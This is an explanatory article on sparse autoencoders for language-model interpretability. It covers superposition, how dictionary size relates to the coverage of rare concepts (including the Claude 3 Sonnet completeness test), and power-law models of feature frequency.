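# Rare features and the dictionary size needed to explain language model activations

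## Activations, features and sparse dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. For large language models, a popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The SAE learns this dictionary during training. Since 2023, these dictionaries have grown from a few hundred entries to tens of millions, and the larger ones continue to contain entries that the smaller ones lacked, often for rarer or narrower things. Researchers disagree about whether this growth levels off.

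A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Interpretability researchers mostly think of a list of 2,304 numbers as an arrow in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

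The individual numbers rarely have a single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No neuron was dedicated to Arabic script. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the twenty inputs that activated it most, and it had just one such input. The model instead represented Arabic script along a direction, a weighted mix of many neurons, 27 of which had sizeable weights.

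### Features as directions

A feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this is Arabic script". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. If w₁ stands for French and w₂ for legal language, a strongly French and mildly legal passage might have the activation 2w₁ + 1w₂. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to expect features to be directions. Most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, so a later layer can pick out a feature in one step if an earlier layer stored it as a direction.

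The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it would make "cat plus car" a feature alongside "cat" and "car". The second, "any property a human can understand", excludes properties that a network may have discovered before people did. They used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. Researchers can study one feature at a time with little trouble from this imprecision, but it makes counting features harder.

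A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, so a model that gave each feature its own perpendicular direction could represent at most 2,304 features. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that the overlap (cosine similarity) between two randomly chosen directions in D dimensions is typically about 1/√D, or about 0.02 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Superposition is the use of nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears faintly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

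Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off in a toy network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present on every input, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. They said it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks, and that working out how many features could fit into a real layer is itself a mathematical problem.

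### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing with nothing to go on but a large pile of activations. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x, multiplies the result by a matrix E, and adds a second offset c. This yields one number for each of the N dictionary entries, large when the activation points the way that entry responds to. A nonlinear rule then sets most of the numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving number by its entry's direction, which is a column of a second matrix D, and adds everything up:

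z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here z is the list of surviving numbers and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. ReLU, the original rule, turns every negative number into zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead uses TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers and turns the rest into zero. The encoder in that paper also omits the offset c.

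Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower a loss. For the ReLU version the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the total activity of the dictionary entries multiplied by λ, which the researcher sets. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of entries, leaving a reader no better able to understand it. TopK needs only the first term, because k fixes the number of active entries. Gao and colleagues point out that TopK also avoids a side effect of the penalty, which pushes every active number towards zero.

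Bricken and colleagues did not use more powerful algorithms for this kind of problem, partly because a stronger method might find structure that the language model itself cannot access.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three features in a plane at 120° to each other, so that w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). Suppose an SAE has three dictionary entries along the same directions and no offsets. A token on which only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, has the activation (2, 0). The encoder first computes 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU then sets the two negative values, which are interference, to zero, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly.

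If feature 2 is also present at strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.866) and the encoder returns 1.5, 0 and −1.5. It misses feature 2 and underestimates feature 1. The decoder rebuilds (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75 against the activation's squared length of 3. If all three features are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), and no method can tell this input from one with no features.

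Adding a fourth entry that points along (0.866, 0.5) and switching to TopK with k = 1 removes the error on the two-feature token. On that token, the new entry scores 1.732, compared with 1.5 for entry 1, and reconstructs the activation exactly. On the earlier token, entry 1 still scores higher, with 2 against 1.732, and the error on both tokens is now zero. But the fourth entry represents features 1 and 2 combined in the proportion two to one, and matches none of the three individual features.

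### Latents, and how to score them

Because of cases like this, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls the dictionary entries latents and keeps the word "feature" for whatever the language model represents. Earlier papers mostly used "feature" for both. The dictionary size N is the number of latents. Sparsity is the number of latents active on a token, written k, or L0 when it is an average.

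In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead in the three SAEs, which left about 12 million alive in the largest. Much of this is due to training technique. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions, but only 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents after they changed the starting values and trained dead latents to reconstruct the leftover error. A useful latent for something that appears once in 50 million tokens will also usually be counted as dead under this test.

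Reconstruction error is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over many tokens. It is usually divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the mean. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 minus this normalized error. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so their error was at most 0.35.

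Good scores on these measures do not guarantee that the latents line up with features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, mixed about 20 of them into each activation, and trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that shares out the active latents over a batch of activations, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When the frequencies ranged from about 6% of activations down to three in a million, all four kinds explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three kinds 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Features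 in real networks may be easier to recover than random directions, so these percentages may not carry over, but it is harder to dismiss the finding that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

The same researchers then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and came about as close on several other tests. I don't think this proves that SAE latents are arbitrary.

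One of the handicaps let each direction drift from its random start as long as its cosine similarity to that start stayed at 0.8 or more. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target, about thirty times the similarity expected by chance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The result does undercut the use of such scores as proof.

The evidence is better for particular latents. In Bricken and colleagues' model, Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which one latent fired, but only 0.13% of the training tokens. Switching that latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they trained a second model from a different random start, latents had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest counterparts in it, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Even so, they took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features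 are a convenient description after the fact.

### Long tails

The artificial features that the SAEs missed were the rare ones, and language also has many rare items. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English from 1961, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, which predicts about 35,000 occurrences for the second word, 23,300 for the third, 70 for the thousandth and only 7 for the ten-thousandth. Zipf's law is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, and a power law has no point that separates common items from rare ones. Real texts follow Zipf's law only roughly. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000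 texts, and one version fitted more than 40% of them. In the word counts plotted in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, frequency falls more steeply among very rare words. If a language model's features have a similar tail, the tail exponent, which measures its steepness, determines how much remains for a larger dictionary to capture.

### Three different counts

"How many features are there?" can be a question about the model, namely how many properties it represents at a given layer. If features are discrete at all, that number exists whether or not anyone trains an SAE. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary covers the same features with less specific latents. They thought that finding the correct number would then matter less than it might seem.

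It can also be a question about how many distinct latents a training method can produce. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had 12 million alive latents, for example, but a better training recipe might have changed that number. Near-duplicates also make distinct latents harder to count. Lieberum and colleagues report a total of more than 30 million latents in their release but note that many of these probably overlap.

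The question may instead be how many latents an SAE needs to reach a chosen error with a chosen number, k, active at a time. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error at the same k. The answer depends heavily on k, as the three features in the plane show. Three latents can rebuild every possible activation exactly if two are active at a time and the encoder can work out the amounts. If only one is active, no finite number of latents is enough, because each new proportion between two features needs its own latent.

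Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 can have a latent pointing in every direction, so it reconstructs every activation perfectly but is "completely structure-less and uninteresting". At infinite width, their TopK SAEs would be optimal before any training. Low error therefore cannot show how many features a model has, because a dictionary can always reduce error by adding entries that explain nothing.

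No real dictionary comes near that limit. If activations pointed evenly in all directions of the 2,304-dimensional space, explaining 65% of their variance with one latent active at a time would take more than 10^500 latents. With 300 active at a time, a few million random directions would explain more than 65%, given an encoder that chose well among them, because they can be combined in so many ways. They would do so even though such activations contain no features. Activations can also have structure that is not a list of separate features. Where they vary smoothly along only a few dimensions, a dictionary of ordinary size can tile the region with latents, and each added latent reduces the error even though the model represents nothing new.

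## Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries: the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment

Reconstruction error can't be used to count a model's features, but a more direct way to find out what a dictionary lacks is to list things the language model can clearly talk about, such as the chemical elements, and look for a latent for each one. Templeton and colleagues did this with their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger SAEs covered rarer concepts, and the frequency below which concepts tended to lack a latent was roughly inversely proportional to the number of alive latents.

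### The completeness test

For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and selected the five latents that fired most strongly on the final token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each one responds to. A person then decided whether any of the explanations singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, just passed, but one that mentioned physicists "such as" Feynman failed.

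Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs (roughly 19 of the 32). Templeton and colleagues concluded that the model contains many more features than they had found.

To see which concepts lack a latent, they ran the test on 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other common meanings and a wide range of frequencies. To estimate each frequency, they searched text similar to the SAEs' training data for the name with a space on either side. Elements that were common in this text almost always had a latent, and those that were rare or absent did not have one. The cut-off was at about the same frequency in all four categories.

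For each SAE, the researchers then found the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent. This frequency was always slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents. The three SAEs had about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million alive latents, so concepts with an even chance were mentioned slightly less than once per 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million tokens, respectively. When the researchers multiplied the concept frequencies by each SAE's number of alive latents, the three curves of coverage against frequency nearly coincided, forming a single S shape.

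Concepts at this threshold occur much less often than the average latent fires. Fewer than 300 of the largest SAE's latents are active on a token, so its average alive latent fires on at most about one token in 39,000. The threshold concept can be up to 300 times rarer than that. A latent for it therefore reduces the SAE's average reconstruction error very little, even if it matters to someone who wants to know what the model represents.

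Templeton and colleagues extended the rule to much rarer concepts. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE should need on the order of a billion alive latents before one stands for that concept alone. They also reasoned that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each latent, its training data must grow in proportion to its size. At 1,000 examples per concept, the billion-latent SAE would need a trillion tokens. In a footnote, they speculated about a link with Zipf's law.

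### How far the rule can be trusted

The frequency count is crude. A search for "lead" with spaces around it also finds the verb, and a search for "gold" misses every mention that comes before a comma or a full stop. The search also misses descriptions that leave out the name, though many of the latents respond to them. But these errors probably shift the threshold by a similar factor for all three SAEs. So the constant in the rule could easily be off, but the finding that the threshold falls in inverse proportion to the number of alive latents is more reliable.

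That proportionality still rests on three SAEs whose alive latent counts span a factor of 11, and the billion-latent estimate is 85 times the largest of those counts. A slightly different slope would change that estimate only slightly. If the threshold fell as 1/N^0.9 or 1/N^1.1, where N is the number of alive latents, a once-in-a-billion concept would need about 1.6 billion or 0.7 billion alive latents, respectively. The bigger risk is that the trend breaks beyond the measured range, for example because the model has no separate features for such rare concepts.

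The largest SAE is also the least certain of the three data points, because its count of alive latents leaves out some of the rare latents that the completeness test is about. A latent that fires at random, on average once every 11.7 million tokens, has a 43% chance of being counted as dead, so the true count may be higher.

A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a latent that matches a concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measured this effect by matching the latents of SAEs for image models to labelled concepts in photographs. The scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, so the researchers subtract the untrained score from the trained one. On one collection of photographs, the corrected score of a BatchTopK SAE peaked at 512 latents and then fell. Templeton and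 colleagues compared their trained SAEs only with each other. Chance matches are probably a smaller problem in their test, since an unrelated latent would seldom get an explanation that singles out Feynman, but an untrained SAE would have been a useful comparison.

Whether a concept near the threshold gets a latent may also depend on the SAE's random initialization. The paper *Position* (2025) found that the link between a feature's frequency and how reliably separate runs learn it grows stronger as the dictionary expands. Templeton and colleagues describe one SAE of each size, so a second run with 34 million latents might learn latents for some of the missing boroughs.

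It is harder to tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text or in Claude 3 Sonnet's matters, because the two texts closely resembled each other and a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The model may have a feature for every borough, but the SAE may have had too few examples of some to learn those features. Or the model's training text may have contained too little about some boroughs for it to develop separate features for them, in which case a larger dictionary would not help.

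A later experiment at Anthropic kept the model fixed and changed only the SAE's training text. According to the September 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, the 34-million-latent SAE had few latents specific to biological weapons. Its most relevant latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data, the resulting SAE had narrower latents, including one for text about modifying pathogens.

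Claude 3 Sonnet had not changed, so its activations already contained the distinctions that the new latents represent. This favours the first explanation, at least for one topic. However, some of the new latents might reflect quirks of the synthetic text. The note also gives no counts, so it cannot show how far the threshold moves for a given amount of added text.

### Coffee shops and street corners

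Two months after the Sonnet paper, its co-author Chris Olah argued in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the features still missing could far outnumber those found. He refers to 13 million features, whereas the paper reports about 12 million alive latents, but the difference is too small to affect an argument about factors of a hundred.

The SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and where its streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets, parks and so on. This suggested to him that there are at least a hundred times as many features, and probably more, with the additional ones correspondingly rarer in the data. Starting from 13 million, that makes at least 1.3 billion.

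The completeness test gives a similar number. If a neighbourhood is mentioned once in 12 million tokens, right at the threshold, then a coffee shop a hundred times rarer is mentioned once in 1.2 billion tokens, and under the rule the dictionary would need about 1.2 billion alive latents. This is weak confirmation, because both calculations assume that when features are a hundred times more numerous, they are also a hundred times rarer.

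Olah saw the same pattern with people. Claude knows who he is, but the SAE was far from having a latent for him. He also suggested that models may have memorization features, which would help them reproduce particular passages from their training data and could be very numerous and extremely sparse. Suppose a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has memorized a 100-token passage that appeared ten times. A feature for that passage alone would be active on 1,000 of those tokens, or one in 10 billion. According to the rule, an SAE with far fewer than 10 billion alive latents would not have a latent for it.

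Olah called these unseen rare features a kind of "dark matter". He thought they might make up the vast majority of a network's features, although each would matter less because it is so rare. Unless dictionary learning becomes orders of magnitude more efficient, researchers may never find features below some frequency.

Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and one step in the argument isn't rigorous. A hundred places per neighbourhood imply a dictionary a hundred times larger only if most other latents also have a hundred related features missing from the dictionary. Latents for Python syntax or for positions in a list probably don't. If one latent in ten is like the neighbourhood latents, the same reasoning gives about eleven times as many features, or 140 million. People, places, products and species could well account for much more than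 a tenth of the dictionary, but Olah doesn't estimate their share.

### Does knowing something require a feature for it?

Both the borough result and Olah's argument rely on inferring what the model's activations contain from the text it can produce. This inference looks doubtful for street corners, because a model can represent a corner by activating its features for both streets. Templeton and colleagues give a similar example, in which "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A grid of 50 streets crossing 50 others has 2,500 corners but needs only 100 street features.

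Coffee shops are less clear-cut. If the model can answer questions about a shop's address, it must store the address somewhere in its weights. But it doesn't need to devote a direction to that shop in the middle layer, the only layer these SAEs cover. Features for cafés, the neighbourhood and the words in the name might be enough to retrieve the address. Templeton and colleagues point out that the SAE's reconstruction can contain information about a concept even when no latent is dedicated to it.

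The overlapping curves partly support the inference. If the model stopped giving concepts their own directions below, say, one mention in 5 million tokens, the largest SAE should have run out of new concepts there, and its curve should have diverged from the other two. It didn't, so there is no sign of a cut-off down to about one mention in 12 million tokens. For rarer concepts, such as the coffee shops, the only evidence is the model's answers.

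Even this assumes that a latent for a concept corresponds to a feature in the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that larger SAEs may learn narrow combinations of concepts because this improves sparsity, not only because smaller SAEs missed something. One latent for "Feynman" can replace three for physics, the 20th century and American men, and such replacements improve average sparsity most for combinations that come up often. An SAE that learned latents this way would also cover common concepts first, whether or not the model had a separate feature for each.

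### Newer dictionaries

More recent public dictionaries do not cover rarer concepts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The widest SAEs have about a million latents, like the smallest of the three for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the rule carries over to Gemma 3, they should have a 50% chance of covering a concept that appears about once in a million tokens.

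The release also includes cross-layer transcoders with up to 512,000 latents for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. A cross-layer transcoder reproduces the computation of one type of sublayer throughout the model, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at a single point. All the layers share the transcoder's latents, so there is no particular reason to expect the same threshold.

*Gemma Scope 2* evaluates reconstruction, how often latents fire, and how well a written explanation predicts when they fire. Explanations were slightly better at predicting rarer latents, which is evidence against the idea that the rare latents in a dictionary are mostly noise. McDougall and colleagues list measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem. Outsiders could run the completeness test on these SAEs, but Google trained them on text from the same distribution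 as Gemma 3's own training text, so a concept's frequency in one would again be hard to separate from its frequency in the other.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports a related test on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The test measured how well the single best latent, or the best 50, could predict the labels in eight datasets, for SAEs of several sizes. The relationship between size and accuracy was "complex and dataset dependent". This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Sonnet result, because a labelled dataset needs plenty of examples of each concept, which favours common concepts that a small SAE may already cover.

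### Training on a narrow domain

If the threshold depends on the SAE's own training text, researchers can capture rare concepts by changing that text instead of enlarging the dictionary. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text, and always within a field that makes up one ten-thousandth of that text. Within the field, the concept appears once in 100,000 tokens, so under the rule, an SAE trained only on text from that field needs only about 100,000 alive latents to capture it.

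Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried this with an existing 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model. They started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used several search methods to find 13.9 million related tokens in a general web corpus. They then continued training the SAE on those tokens and, for comparison, on the full corpus instead. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the specialised SAEs damaged its predictions on physics text less than the comparison SAE did at the same sparsity.

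To measure coverage of rare terms, they listed the ten tokens that each latent's direction most strongly promotes when passed straight to the model's output. They counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. This is a looser test than the one on Claude 3 Sonnet, because a token can appear in a latent's top ten without the latent representing the token's concept.

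The researchers also changed the training objective so that it gives more weight to the examples an SAE reconstructs worst. In place of the average loss, they minimised

(1/t) log(average of e^(tL))

where L is the loss on one example and t is a setting called the tilt. With two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, a tilt near zero gives their average, 2. A tilt of 1 gives 2.43 and a tilt of 10 gives 2.93, close to the worse of the two. In the physics SAEs, coverage of rare tokens rose with the tilt. A small SAE trained from scratch in this way had a lower maximum error but a slightly higher average error.

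Their most concrete result comes from a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then switched off the SAE latents most responsible for the gender signal and tested the classifier on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the lowest accuracy among these four groups, which was 24.4% before they switched off any latents.

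| SAEs used | General | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| 32,768 latents, classifier retrained afterwards | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| Cut to 4,096 latents, classifier retrained afterwards | 57.1% | 88.5% |

On the biographies, 908 latents were active in the specialised SAEs and 602 in the general ones. Before the classifier was retrained, specialised SAEs with 4,096 latents did slightly better than general SAEs eight times their size. At full size, retraining the classifier almost eliminates the difference between specialised and general SAEs. The small general SAEs are a weak baseline, since Muhamed and colleagues made them by keeping only the first 4,096 latents of the large ones. The experiment shows that specialisation helps within a domain, but it provides little evidence about the rarest concepts, because gender and nursing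 are not rare.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on medical text also reconstruct activations better, explaining 15–20% more variance than broad-domain SAEs, and that their latents align more closely with clinical concepts.

Narrow SAEs are most useful to someone who already knows which rare concepts to look for. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the seed text, and a poor seed can leave out the concepts of interest. Specialisation also doesn't greatly reduce the total number of latents needed for complete coverage. In the example above, covering all 10,000 fields with 100,000 latents each would again take a billion latents, minus any the fields could share.

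## Power-law frequencies and what they predict

How many latents complete coverage would take depends on how quickly features get rarer further down the list. Number the features from the most common to the rarest, and let p_i be the fraction of tokens on which feature i is present. In the simplest case, the frequencies follow a power law:

p_i = C / i^(1+α)

The constant C sets the overall level, and α is the tail exponent. The thousandth feature is ten times rarer than the hundredth at α = 0, which is Zipf's law, and about 32 times rarer at α = 0.5.

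### The on-or-off model

Suppose that every feature is either on or off and has the same strength s whenever it is on. Suppose also that the features' directions are perpendicular, and that an SAE with N latents learns the N most common features perfectly, with one latent for each. By Pythagoras' theorem, each missing feature then adds s² to the squared error on every token where it is present. The average error is therefore s² times the summed frequencies of all the missing features:

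error = s² (p_(N+1) + p_(N+2) + …) ≈ s² C N^(−α) / α

The last step approximates the sum with an integral, which is very accurate for large N. At α = 0.5, for example, the frequencies of all features after the 100th add up to 0.20 C and those of all features after the 400th add up to 0.10 C, so using four times as many latents halves the error.

In this model, the error never levels off. Each doubling of the dictionary removes the same fraction of the remaining error, 29% at α = 0.5, whether the SAE grows from 1,000 latents to 2,000 or from 1 billion to 2 billion.

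This derivation comes from work on language models, not SAEs. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or the skill of continuing a numbered list. They assumed that how often each quantum is needed for a prediction follows a power law, and that larger models learn more quanta, starting with the most useful. If each prediction depends on a single quantum, and every quantum improves the predictions that need it by the same amount, then the loss of a model with n quanta exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−α). The sum is the same as above, with quanta in place of features and prediction loss in place of squared error.

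The researchers tested the learning order on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. Networks with 10 to 500 neurons learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. They learned each one fairly abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. The results were noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because a network's random starting values influenced which subtasks it learned.

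*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law for subtasks from more basic assumptions, but its model suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel rather than strictly one after another. The error can still fall as N^(−α) when an SAE doesn't learn features strictly in order of frequency. If it misses some features slightly more common than the Nth and learns some slightly rarer ones, the error changes by a constant factor but the exponent stays the same, provided that the range of ranks affected is the same proportion of N at every dictionary size.

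There is some evidence that SAEs behave this way. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and sorted each SAE's latents by mean squared activation. An SAE with 65,536 latents, cut to roughly its top 16,000, outperformed an SAE trained at that smaller size. So a small dictionary does seem to resemble the most important part of a large one. The resemblance is imperfect, because an SAE with 32,768 latents did better still when cut to the same size. Peter and Søgaard think this is because the largest SAE splits some latents into several more specific ones.

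### What it costs to reduce the error

To cut the error tenfold, the dictionary must grow by a factor of 10^(1/α). This factor is extremely sensitive to α, and estimates of α vary widely.

One speculative way to estimate α is to treat features as quanta and use the rate at which language models improve with size. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model's loss should fall as a power of its parameter count, with exponent α. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on six models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found 0.076 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, while Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found 0.34 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. One reason for the gap is that Hoffmann and colleagues' fit includes a constant loss that no model can remove, so the remaining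 loss falls faster.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the frequencies of quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient, which describes how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that the model uses the same machinery to predict them. Many groups made sense, such as one of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. When the researchers plotted group size against rank on logarithmic axes, the slope between the 100th and 1,000th groups was about −1.24, which corresponds to α = 0.24.

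| α | Error removed by each doubling | Latents needed to halve the error | Latents needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 0.34 | 21% | 8 times | 870 times |
| 0.24 | 15% | 18 times | 15,000 times |
| 0.07 | 5% | 20,000 times | 2 × 10^14 times |

The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 11.7 million alive latents. A tenfold reduction would require increasing that number to about 1.2 billion at α = 0.5, about 10 billion at α = 0.34, and about 2 × 10^21 at α = 0.07. The last figure is far more than the number of tokens in any model's training data.

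The gradient measurement doesn't narrow this down much. Michaud and colleagues put its uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so α could be between 0.04 and 0.44, and a tenfold reduction could take from 190 to 10^25 times as many latents. They also found that a toy version of the grouping procedure gave similar-looking curves when they added enough noise. They consider the assumption that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces to be their riskiest. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one, so if quanta exist, most predictions must use several of them.

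### An endless tail needs α above zero

The frequencies p_i must also have a finite sum if the average number of features present on a token is finite, because the sum equals that average. For example, a feature present on a tenth of tokens contributes 0.1 to the average.

For any α above zero, the feature frequencies have a finite sum even if the list of features never ends. The sum is 2.6 C at α = 0.5 and 14.9 C at α = 0.07. Under Zipf's law, the first M frequencies add up to approximately C (ln M + 0.58), which is 14.4 C for a million features and 21.3 C for a billion. This sum grows without limit, so with an endless list the average token would have infinitely many active features. Zipf's law can therefore hold only up to some last feature, or up to a point where the frequencies start to fall faster. Michaud and colleagues require α to be above zero for this reason.

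With a cutoff, Zipf's law predicts a different error curve. If there are exactly a billion features, a dictionary of a million latents leaves 32% of the error, 10 million leave 22%, 100 million leave 11%, and a billion leave none. Each tenfold increase up to a billion removes about 11 percentage points. A researcher with three SAEs of up to 10 million latents would see steady progress and no sign that the number of features was finite.

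When counting features, a deviation of 0.07 from the ideal Zipf exponent of −1 determines whether an endless tail is possible. For ordinary text, it often makes sense to ignore such small deviations. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026), for example, uses the ideal exponent throughout and treats deviations as minor corrections.

The frequencies of the most common features are also limited, because no feature can be present on more than 100% of tokens. If the power law held from the first feature, C could be at most 1, and the average token would have at most 2.6 features at α = 0.5. SAEs typically use dozens or hundreds of latents per token. If the model has close to that many features active at once, the most common ones must follow a flatter curve. *SynthSAEBench*, which generates artificial activations for testing SAEs, accordingly uses a power law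 with both a highest and a lowest allowed frequency. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) argues more generally that heavy-tailed frequency distributions must eventually taper off, since the variation in relative counts is finite. That argument limits how common the most common components can be, but not how rare the rarest can be.

A flatter start doesn't change the growth factors in the table for large dictionaries, but it does change the error left at a given size. For example, p_i = (50/(i+50))^1.5 starts at 97%, drops to 35% by the 50th feature and then approaches a power law with α = 0.5, giving about 100 features per token. An SAE with a million latents would miss only 0.7% of feature occurrences, so it would have almost no error despite lacking infinitely many features. With α = 0.07 and p_i = (7/(i+7))^1.07, which also gives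 about 100 features per token, the same size dictionary would miss 44%.

### Why the threshold falls as 1/N

In the completeness test on Claude 3 Sonnet, concepts with a frequency below about 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents, tended to lack a latent. Under Zipf's law, an SAE that learns the most common features first should show this pattern. If it has learned N features, the rarest has a frequency proportional to 1/N, so a dictionary ten times larger includes features ten times rarer. Templeton and colleagues note, for example, that the millionth feature would be ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth.

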